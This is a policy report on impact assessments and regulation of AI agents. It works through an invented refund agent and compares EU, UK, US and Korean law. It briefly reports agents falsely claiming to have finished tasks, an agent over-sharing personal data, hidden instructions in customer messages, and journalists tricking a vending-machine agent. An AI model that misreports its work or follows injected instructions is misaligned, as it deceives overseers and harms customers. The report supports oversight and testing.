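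The sources disagree about payments. IMDA lists them among the irreversible actions that an organisation might require a person to approve. Nannini and colleagues think requiring a person to approve every financial action is too crude, because it treats a small routine payment like a large and suspicious one. They would have the system decide case by case whether approval is needed, using live information such as the model's confidence and how vulnerable the affected person is.

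Approving all 4,000 daily cases at one minute each would take 67 hours a day, or more than eight full-time employees. Deciding case by case whether to require approval makes better use of people's time, but Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system does this to the standard they think the AI Act requires. It would also be harder to audit, because the reviewer would have to check the method that sorts the cases as well as the agent. For now, the retailer could use a simpler rule, which a reviewer could check in an afternoon, and require approval for refunds above a fixed amount, such as €200, and for claims that look unusual.

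There is another reason for some human involvement. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and actions that affect people. The refund agent combines all three, because it reads messages from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions, can see customers' orders and payment details, and pays or refuses refunds.

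The assessment should also show that approval works in practice. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a low rate or a very quick answer may mean they have stopped paying attention. However, a low rate might only mean that the agent is usually right. In the refund example, a perfect reviewer would overrule 48 of the day's 4,000 decisions, or 1.2%. Mixing in a few cases with known errors would be a better test.

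### Testing the whole agent

A model's test scores reveal little about how an agent behaves once a company has given it tools and customers. Pallikala and Hariprasad imagine an email agent that completes 95% of its tasks but reads private messages it does not need, or takes irreversible steps without asking, neither of which would change its completion rate. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent finishes the task, follows company policy, calls the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors, all in conditions as close as possible to real use.

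Two of its case studies involve problems that a test of the model alone could easily miss. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on all the information it had.

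In the other case, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's internal agent would reveal information to staff who had no right to it. The testers used seven accounts with different permissions and asked increasingly indirect questions, such as a property employee's question about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

The developer can supply tests of the model, but only the deployer can run tests like these, because they depend on the deployer's data, permissions and policies. Reed and colleagues add that an agent from an outside supplier may take risks that the company using it would not, and that such differences are hard to spot. A cautious retailer, for example, would want to know what the agent does when a claim is doubtful.

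The tests also have to be large. At an error rate of 0.2%, a test of 500 cases would contain one wrongful refund on average. An agent with three times that error rate would produce one or none in about a fifth of such tests, so the retailer could easily mistake it for the better agent. Even if an agent made no wrongful refunds in 1,500 cases, the retailer could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about 0.2%.

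Testing cannot cover everything the agent might do. Nannini and colleagues calculate the number of possible routes through a task as the number of tools raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent with seven tools therefore has 117,649 possible routes through a six-step task.

Pallikala and Hariprasad offer the most detailed method for judging test results. They divide conduct into five areas, each with four or five criteria, and give 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. They then convert the points in each area to a score out of 10. User control and avoiding harm each count for 25% of the total, honesty for 20%, and privacy and accountability for 15% each.

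The total could hide a serious failure. An agent with full marks in four areas and none for accountability would score 8.5 out of 10, even if its records were useless for investigating complaints. Pallikala and Hariprasad partly guard against this by requiring the evidence to accompany the score, and they say that scores cannot replace a risk analysis specific to the agent's field. A regulator would do better to set a minimum score for each area.

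Pallikala and Hariprasad's rules of evidence are more useful than the total score. For each test, raters record what the agent had authority to do, which permissions it used, what data it opened and whether it asked for confirmation. They judge the agent's actions and disregard its stated intentions. Pallikala and Hariprasad also plan to have two raters score some material independently to check that they agree, but only in their review of existing benchmarks.

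The agent's own report is poor evidence that it finished a task. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks when the systems they were working on showed they had not. A test of the refund agent should therefore compare its log with the payment records.

### Customers, workers and other agents

Wrongful refusals are easy for the retailer to overlook because its accounts would show them as savings. In the invented example, 1% of 4,000 cases a day means 40 customers do not get money they are owed. If those claims also average €80, the retailer keeps €3,200 a day that belongs to its customers, five times what it loses through wrongful refunds. The only way to find most wrongful refusals is to have staff re-decide a random sample of refused cases.

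An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a tenth of cases come from customers writing in a second language, and they receive 12 of the 40 wrongful refusals. Their error rate would be 3%, against 0.8% for everyone else. ISO/IEC lists the languages and regions where a system operates among the things to document, and separates people the system affects directly from other interested parties. A family member waiting for the money would be among the other interested parties.

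Effects on workers get less attention, and Pallikala and Hariprasad have no separate area for them. IMDA warns that agents often take over the simple tasks on which new employees learn, so staff may eventually forget how to do critical work by hand. This affects safety as well as jobs, because a company that no longer had enough people to do the work would hesitate to stop its agent. If the retailer stopped its agent and each case took a person five minutes, it would need more than 40 people to handle a day's claims. Staff will often know before managers do whether they could still do the work without the agent, so the assessors should ask them.

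Agents can also conflict with one another. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each might pass its own tests, but the customer would be offered a refund and then denied it, so someone has to test the two agents together.

An agent that delegates work is harder to assess. Nannini and colleagues think the ISO/IEC standard works well for a single agent but offers no method for one that passes tasks to others. People affected by the agent that receives a task may not appear in the assessment of the agent that delegated it. A company could make an inventory for each agent and combine them, but only if it knows in advance which agents will take part.

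### Monitoring, stopping and redress

The cost of an error depends partly on how long it lasts. If the retailer takes three days to discover the wrongful refunds, the loss rises from €640 to €1,920. That is still small enough that a reviewer might reasonably accept it rather than pay for constant checking. The time needed to stop the agent matters far more, because cutting it from two hours to 30 minutes would reduce the maximum loss from €300,000 to €75,000.

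Two hours may also be optimistic if nobody has tested it. The retailer could hold a drill and record how long it takes to notice a simulated fault, reach someone with authority and block the payments. The estimate of maximum loss should cover all of that time. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, from a scheduled review to an immediate halt, and refusing actions by default when no human supervisor is available.

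Nannini and colleagues prefer to keep as much of the agent running as possible, so when one action needs approval, only the steps that depend on it should wait. This makes sense for a routine query about a large refund, since other customers need not wait. But it would be a mistake if the retailer suspected that an attacker had taken control of the agent, because the retailer could not know which of the other steps were safe.

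The sources offer little on redress. IMDA wants users to have a human contact if the agent malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision. Pallikala and Hariprasad include a criterion for whether the agent acknowledges its errors. Neither asks how often appeals succeed or how long customers wait for their money, which would show whether the contact is any use. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds to 40 customers a day and only ten appeal, a perfect appeals process would still leave 30 without their money. The retailer should therefore look for similar cases whenever an appeal reveals a fault.

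### Changes that require a new assessment

ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life and updating the assessment as needed. IMDA gives more specific triggers for reassessment, including a new model or modified tool, a change in the business, unusual behaviour or worsening performance, and new legal requirements. Nannini and colleagues would add regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so the company can tell what has changed since the last assessment. They also want automatic alerts for runtime drift, which may happen without a single event to mark it.

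The invented refund agent shows why a reviewer needs more than one figure to judge a change.

| Change | Maximum loss in two hours | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | €300,000 | €640 a day in wrongful refunds; 40 wrongful refusals a day |
| Cap per refund rises to €1,000 | €600,000 | The daily cost may hardly move if few claims exceed €500 |
| New tool issues store credit of up to €200, at most 300 times an hour | €420,000 | The new tool needs its own tests |
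| New tool pays 50 refunds at once, and the hourly limit counts each batch as one | €15 million | One mistake can affect 50 customers |
| New instruction to refuse doubtful claims doubles wrongful refusals | €300,000 | 80 wrongful refusals a day; wrongful refunds probably fall |

The batch tool is the most dangerous change, even though the retailer has not loosened any of its written limits. The cap is still €500 and the hourly limit is still 300, but the tool changes what the hourly limit means. A reviewer would notice this only by returning to the inventory and recalculating the maximum.

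The new instruction is a problem for IMDA's approach, which sorts changes by type. Minor changes such as "prompt refinements" may get a lighter review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions could easily pass as a refinement, but here another 40 customers a day lose their refunds because of it. It would be safer to rerun a standard set of tests after every change and base the depth of the review on the results.

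### What to publish

Much of an assessment could be public with little risk. IMDA already advises companies to tell users what an agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact about a problem. Workday, a business software company, gives users of its agents factsheets that list what each agent can and cannot do. For example, its recruitment agent can review candidates against a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions.

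Exact limits are different because publishing them would help people evade them. If the retailer published that a person reviews every refund above €200, a fraudster would claim €199. Alert settings, the hourly limit and the time needed to stop the agent would also help someone plan an attack. Secrecy offers only limited protection, since a patient fraudster could find the review threshold by making claims of different sizes. The retailer should therefore set its limits on the assumption that attackers know them. It should give the exact numbers to a regulator or auditor instead of publishing them.

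The companies in IMDA's case studies disclosed roughly this much. Dayos published its risk levels and the share of requests in each. Terminal 3 explained how its payroll limit works and said that it consists of base salaries plus a margin, but did not give the amount. Readers can judge the design from such descriptions, but must take the companies' word that it works.

Trade secrecy justifies withholding the agent's full instructions, the test cases and suppliers' prices. Published test cases would also lose their value, because a developer could train the agent to pass them. It is harder to justify keeping error rates secret. A retailer may not want competitors to know that it wrongly refuses 40 customers a day, but individual customers have no other way to discover a pattern, which matters especially if one group fares much worse than the rest. Error rates should be public, along with the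 results of appeals.

Regulators can usually insist on seeing the rest. Nannini and colleagues note that authorities enforcing the EU AI Act can request documentation and source code. The retailer has no such power over its agent's supplier, and a small retailer has little leverage to demand what a supplier considers confidential. IMDA advises organisations to ask for disclosures about what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to check that it keeps records of its tool calls. If the supplier refuses, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

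## The case for using existing risk-based law

A retailer in the EU that uses an AI agent to rank job applicants already has to assess the risks to them, even though no EU law defines an agent. Defenders of existing risk-based law use cases like this to argue that the law should regulate how a system is used and how it affects people, whatever the technology. An employer who rejects older applicants does them the same harm with an agent as with a spreadsheet, so defenders think the same rules should cover both.

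Nannini and colleagues think legislators left the word "agent" out of the AI Act on purpose. The Act defines an AI system by its functions, so legislators don't have to rewrite the definition whenever engineers change the design. Most agents have much the same design anyway, with a language model that calls tools. They argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

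Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that complying with the EU AI Act is difficult for companies. By early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A defender of the Act could fairly count that in its favour, since the requirements would keep such an agent off the market without the law having to set a threshold of autonomy.

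Suppose the retailer has two agents. Its recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. Its general office agent reads staff email, edits documents and manages calendars.

### Which agents are high-risk

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers both an agent that seeks permission for every step and one that never does. It applies to machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It refers to autonomy only as something that varies between systems.

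The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because their developer intends them for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruitment agent is high-risk.

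A developer can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking applicants by their likely job performance is profiling. An agent that only booked interviews with candidates a recruiter had already chosen would have a much better claim.

The office agent is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses in its contracts, instructions and sales material. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed a manager using the agent to sort job applications.

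This closes much of the gap that supporters of an autonomy trigger complain about. It may even go too far, because almost any capable office agent can sort job applications, so a supplier that never mentioned hiring could face the full set of high-risk duties. Most suppliers will probably exclude hiring in all their documents and keep selling the same agent.

The draft also covers agents that work together. A supplier might split the recruitment agent into one agent that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that writes the shortlist. The European Commission would treat them as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if one of them would be exempt on its own. A tool that only books meeting rooms could stay outside that system if it is separable and its output does not influence the decision about a candidate.

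Adding human approval does not take a system off the high-risk list. A recruitment agent is still high-risk if a recruiter signs off every rejection, although the recruiter's role can help to show that the agent's task is only preparatory. The Commission and the supporters of an autonomy trigger disagree on this point. Under Interface's scale, a developer could limit its liability by building in approval steps, but under the Commission's draft those steps would not remove the system's high-risk status. The Commission's approach is safer where people approve actions out of habit, as users of Claude Code may. But it gives developers less reason to offer users real control, though the Act makes up for this by requiring human oversight of every high-risk system.

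The refund agent from the previous section would probably stay outside the list no matter how independently it acted or how much money it could move. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the eight existing areas. Defenders would reply that a shopper who is wrongly refused an €80 refund can turn to consumer law or their card company, while a rejected applicant may never learn what happened. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it is less convincing for an agent that refuses thousands of people a month, most of whom never complain.

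The guidelines are not final. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

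Companies need help working out which of their AI uses are high-risk under the EU AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The study dates from March 2023, before legislators had settled the Act's text, so the share may well be lower now, but some cases are still unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues do not know, for instance, whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as part of a "vocational training institution", which would make it high-risk.

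### What the developer must document

The developer that sells the recruitment agent must run a risk management process throughout the agent's life and keep a technical file on its design, data and testing. The agent must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee and stop it. The developer must give the retailer instructions covering the agent's accuracy, known limitations, foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, its performance for different groups of people. Before selling the agent, the developer must sign a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements and register the agent in an EU database.

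The developer of a recruitment system checks all this itself. No authority approves the agent before sale, and no outside body has to test it. The file would still contain much of what the retailer needs for its own assessment, particularly the test results that only the developer can supply.

The accuracy figure may mean less than it appears to. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a right answer, which many tasks given to agents lack. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local policy. Choosing between two good applicants is similar. The technical standards meant to explain the requirement describe how to measure accuracy but set no minimum, so the developer decides what level is sufficient.

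Part of this criticism applies to any law that relies on test results, including one triggered by autonomy. Some recruitment errors are also undisputed, such as rejecting a candidate for lacking a licence listed on the CV. A developer can count these errors and compare them across groups, even if it cannot say who the best candidate was.

The retailer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the agent and keep its logs. It must also tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, and a candidate seriously affected by the decision can demand an explanation of the system's role.

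### When the deployer must write an impact assessment

The retailer does not need to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, although its recruitment agent is high-risk. Article 27 of the Act requires an assessment from public bodies, and from private organisations that provide public services, such as schools and hospitals, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. Other private companies need one only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council that used the same recruitment agent would therefore need an assessment, as would a bank that used an agent to score loan applicants.

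Gardhouse and colleagues call this scope narrow and list employment management among the uses that do not trigger the duty. This is correct for private employers, who do most of the hiring, but not for public employers.

The city council's assessment would have to describe:

- the council's processes in which it will use the agent
- how long and how often it intends to use the agent
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
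- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the developer's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the council will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures

The council must finish the assessment before it first uses the agent and update it when any of these things change. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one done by the developer. It then sends the results to the national supervisory authority. Because it is a public authority, it also enters a summary in the EU database, which is public for most uses.

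Article 27 requires much less than the assessment described in the previous section. The council does not have to consider alternatives to an agent, list the agent's tools and permissions, or work out how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it. The council could answer all six points honestly without mentioning that the agent can send 10,000 rejection emails in an hour. The duty is also weaker than the developer's because the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to 3% of turnover includes the deployer's ordinary duties but not Article 27. The penalty for skipping the assessment therefore depends on national law.

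The GDPR covers much of what Article 27 misses. It requires a data protection impact assessment for, among other cases, systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. The recruitment agent closely fits this description. The retailer must describe the processing and its purpose, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. To show that the agent is necessary, the retailer has to explain why a less intrusive method would not work, which is close to the question about alternatives.

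This duty applies well beyond the uses on the AI Act's list. European data protection authorities have published nine warning signs, including large-scale processing, new technology and data about employees, and they advise that a system with two of them usually needs an assessment. By that test, the office agent that reads everyone's email almost certainly needs one. The refund agent probably does too, because it uses new technology to handle 4,000 customers' cases a day. This duty gives defenders of existing law a better argument than anything in the AI Act, because the GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not depend on a list of uses.

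The GDPR also contains something like an autonomy trigger. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. Article 22 may therefore still apply to the retailer if its recruiter nearly always accepts the agent's ranking. European law can evidently test for autonomy when it also tests for serious effects.

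The GDPR protects only people whose data an organisation processes. An agent could wipe a factory's control software or empty a company's bank account without putting personal data at risk. Applicants will also rarely see the assessment, since the retailer can keep it private.

### What the model rules add

The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must give the companies that build on it enough information for a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

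The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order, so it may cover leading models that the order would have missed.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It is voluntary, and Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must test models with tools and scaffolding where these are likely to be used, so the tests cover the model working as an agent. The developer must send the AI Office a report on the results and its safeguards by the time the model goes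 on sale.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

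Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise most of the Act's approach to agents, find the Code comparatively comprehensive on unreliable behaviour. They think it works better against a single harmful action than against an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy over a long task. The Code does very little for the retailer's applicants, because unfair rejection is not among the four risks and the developer's report goes to the AI Office, not to the retailer.

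### Duties that have not started yet

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay.

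Article 27 is among the postponed duties, so no one yet has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The rules for general-purpose models already apply. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, the retailer can run its recruitment agent with a data protection impact assessment and none of the AI Act's high-risk safeguards. After that date, systems on the market before the Act's cut-off will mostly stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

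The delay weakens the defenders' case more than any single gap in the text does, because they are asking legislators to rely on rules that nobody has yet enforced against a high-risk agent. They can answer that a new law on autonomous agents would probably arrive even later, since it would take years to pass and need its own technical standards. That is a good reason to keep the Act, but it does little to help people who apply for jobs in 2027.

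### Rules written for finished products

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats AI as a set of separate products whose risks a developer can identify before sale. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it is given after sale, and on where it is used.

In an Anthropic experiment, the company's model Claude ran an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic. The same system then ran a vending machine at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A test at Anthropic's office would have been a poor guide to how it behaved when journalists tried to trick it.

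Defenders can point out that the Act's duties continue after the sale. Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks throughout the system's life, and another article requires it to collect data on how the system performs in use. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this suits agents better than a one-off test, but they object that Article 9 covers only risks the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the retailer connects the recruitment agent to a database of customer complaints, and the agent starts marking down applicants who once complained, the developer may have had no way to prevent it.

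The GDPR has a similar weakness. A data protection impact assessment describes a set of operations, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a company can describe in advance what data an agent will use and why. The regulation does require a review when the risk changes. That would work for the complaints database, since someone at the retailer had to connect it, but not if the agent found the complaints in a shared folder and began using them without anyone noticing.

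An autonomy trigger would not keep assessments accurate over time, because it only determines which agents need one. In this paper, Gardhouse and colleagues recommend paying more attention to agents' tools, permissions and surroundings, and making more use of contract, tort and financial law. They do not propose an autonomy trigger, but they share the worry that state laws such as California's SB 53 will miss capable agents from smaller companies.

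### Divided responsibility

The office agent shows how responsibility can shift from one company to another. Suppose its supplier clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, as the Commission's draft would require, but a manager at the retailer uses it to rank applicants anyway. By changing the agent's purpose, the retailer may become, in law, the provider of a high-risk system. It would then be responsible for the technical file, the risk management process and the declaration of conformity for software it did not build.

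The Digital Omnibus was meant to help companies in this position by requiring the original supplier to give the new provider technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that none of this applies if the supplier "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier that follows the draft guidelines carefully therefore avoids high-risk status and, very probably, the duty to help, which would leave the retailer with duties it could hardly fulfil.

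Defenders would say that the retailer should not have used the agent for hiring, and that the law is right to make the retailer stop. That is fair if the retailer knows the rule, as a large company with a legal department probably will. A shop with 20 employees and a cheap subscription probably won't know it.

Information can also get lost when everyone uses the product as intended. The retailer's data protection assessment may have to consider whether the model was lawfully trained on personal data, according to an opinion of the European Data Protection Board that Gardhouse and colleagues discuss. Only the model's developer knows where the data came from, and that information has to reach the retailer through the company that built the recruitment agent. The Act gives companies further down the chain few ways to demand more detail than they receive.

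Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the Act's rules on human oversight. The developer must design the agent so that people can oversee it, but may leave some of the oversight measures to the deployer. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and appoint competent people, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this clearly obliges it to set up a complex system of oversight. Defenders of the existing law have the stronger argument, at least on paper. The Act requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer that ignored those measures would not be following the instructions. How much a regulator could enforce would depend on how precisely the developer wrote the instructions.

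### Who would check

A company can comply on paper while its agent misbehaves, so regulators also have to monitor agents in use. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act relies too much on what companies report before release. After release, developers must report a serious incident only if someone can establish a causal link to the system. With an agent, the cause may lie in the model, an outside tool, the retailer's settings or a combination of these.

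Supervision is divided too. If the recruitment agent's developer built it on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If one company made both, the AI Office generally supervises both.

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models, employed 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. Gardhouse and colleagues put the AI Office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

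On paper, the authorities have extensive powers. They can request documents and source code, demand datasets, inspect premises without notice and order a system off the market. People affected by an agent can complain to an authority, but the Act does not let them sue, so they would need to sue under the GDPR or another law.

Defenders of existing law argue persuasively that a law triggered by autonomy would need inspectors with the same rare skills and would send them reports on many more agents, including harmless ones. If the AI Office cannot supervise recruitment agents properly, it is unlikely to do better when it must also supervise every autonomous calendar assistant. The staff shortage is mostly a reason to hire more people, whichever law they enforce.

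### Britain's existing rules

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it relies on existing law more than the EU does. Reed and colleagues examine three British regimes that would apply to agents. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to reassess it before making a significant change to the service. A platform that handed its moderation to an agent would probably have to reassess. British data protection law requires impact assessments much like the EU's. In financial services, named senior managers are responsible for particular parts of a firm and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

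All three regimes place the duty on the firm that carries out the regulated activity. Reed and colleagues object that a firm can sensibly answer for a risk only if it knows about the risk and can control it. A bank that relies on an autonomous agent may be able to do neither. They also quote the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review, which warns that regulators may not always be able to identify who is responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions.

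Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the regulated firm, in this case the bank, primarily responsible while recognising what developers and integrators contributed, knew and could have prevented. They also think reviewing a firm's conduct after the event will no longer control risk well enough, and want regulators to become more active.

A defender of the present rules could answer much of this. A bank that cannot predict its agent still knows that the agent is unpredictable, and can cap its payments or withhold its access to customers' accounts. The standard for reasonable steps should become stricter as an agent becomes harder to predict. This answer fails where the bank could not have learned of a particular defect. British law would then have to apply to the developer, which the financial and platform rules were not designed to do. Reed and colleagues have found a gap, but they would fill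 it by extending existing regimes along the supply chain, without a separate law for autonomous agents.

### South Korea's lighter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also regulates by use. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, transport, loan decisions and hiring. These duties would probably cover the recruitment agent but not the refund agent.

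Under Article 35 of the Korean Act, a business offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI should make an effort to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. The wording does not make this assessment mandatory, and the Act sets no fine for skipping it. Instead, public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had this assessment.

The Korean duty covers private businesses that Article 27 leaves out, including those that offer hiring tools, but it requires much less of them. Preference in public purchasing could be an effective incentive for companies that sell to ministries and hospitals, but it gives no incentive to those that sell only to private employers. Fines under the Act, for breaches such as failing to tell users about AI, are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least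 a year before imposing any.

None of the duties in the table begins at a set level of autonomy.

| Duty | Trigger | Author | Timing | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk documentation | Use listed in Annex III, or role in a regulated product | Developer | Before sale, then kept current; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Database entry, public for most uses; full file to authorities on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal from the market |
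| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Most Annex III uses by public bodies and providers of public services; credit scoring and life and health insurance by anyone | Deployer | Before first use, then updated; from 2 December 2027 | Results to the authority; public authorities register a summary | Set by national law |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Processing of personal data likely to put people at high risk | Organisation that decides why and how to use the data, usually the deployer | Before processing; review when the risk changes; in force | Not required | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
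| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Most capable models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Model developer | During development, at release and afterwards; in force | Reports to the AI Office; limited public summaries | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content | Running a platform for users' content or a search service | Platform | Before significant changes, and kept current; in force | Summary from the largest services | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
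| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 35 | High-impact AI in listed areas | Business offering the product or service | In advance; in force | Not required | None for skipping it; public buyers favour assessed products |

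## The case for narrower duties: notices and transparency reports

Some critics of broad assessment mandates think that an impact assessment for every deployment would cost more than it is worth, and would require only notices to the people affected and safety reports from the largest developers. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state, which required impact assessments. It moved to narrower duties in May 2026, replacing that law before any company had to comply with it.

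### What a broad mandate costs

An assessment costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose an assessment of a recruitment agent costs $10,000 in staff time and legal advice. A retailer that receives 50,000 applications a year would pay 20 cents per application, while a shop that receives 100 would pay $100. That is probably more than the agent saves, so the shop would either give up the agent or ignore the law.

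Legislators can exempt small companies. Colorado's 2024 law spared most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from writing assessments, as long as they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data. But the exemption did not cover small developers, so a ten-person start-up selling a recruitment agent would still have had to document it for every customer.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, Stanford, 2023) shows that even a simple duty to list AI systems can be hard to carry out. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, and small agencies struggled more than large ones. An earlier attempt to compile such an inventory had taken about 30 Stanford students more than a year.

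Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. Customs and Border Protection left its facial scanning off the list. In New York City, officials worried that a proposed definition would cover "every calculator and Excel document". A company that cannot tell whether a law applies to it has to either pay a lawyer to find out or assess all its systems in case it does.

Narrower laws have vague terms too, so vagueness is a weaker reason to prefer them than critics suggest. But caution is cheaper under narrower laws. A retailer that is unsure whether it owes applicants a notice can add a paragraph to its application form, but if it is unsure whether it owes an assessment, it has to spend the full $10,000 to be safe.

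Guha and colleagues also worry that developers will update a system less often if every new version needs a lot of manual paperwork. Many updates fix faults, and delaying them is a serious problem when an agent has a security hole. A law could let developers make urgent repairs first and document them afterwards.

### Rules that miss their target

Guha and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which they call the "regulatory alignment problem". A rule may fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, or it may serve one value at the expense of another.

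Their example of the first problem is a US hiring guideline. Regulators treat it as a sign of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the majority group. Suppose a recruitment agent shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the agent fails the test. Its developer could make it pass by removing the information that differs most between men and women, even if that information is the best predictor of job performance. The agent would then choose worse candidates and might be no fairer to any of them.

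The second problem is that the retailer cannot check its agent for ethnic bias without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. When a presidential order required federal agencies to assess their effects on racial equity, 21 of 25 agencies reported that data problems hindered the work.

Guha and colleagues apply this analysis to four kinds of regulation:

- Disclosure fails if the developer cannot produce the information or the reader cannot use it. Federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessment ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts, and developers may be unable to predict them.
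- Registration needs a test for which systems to register, and the test may have little to do with danger. The Center for AI Policy, which later designed the Autonomy Passport, once proposed registering models that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. An exam score is a poor guide to whether an agent will empty a bank account.
- Licensing can protect large companies from competition, because they can best afford to qualify.
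- Auditing needs independent auditors and agreed standards, and no US agency was ready to supply either.

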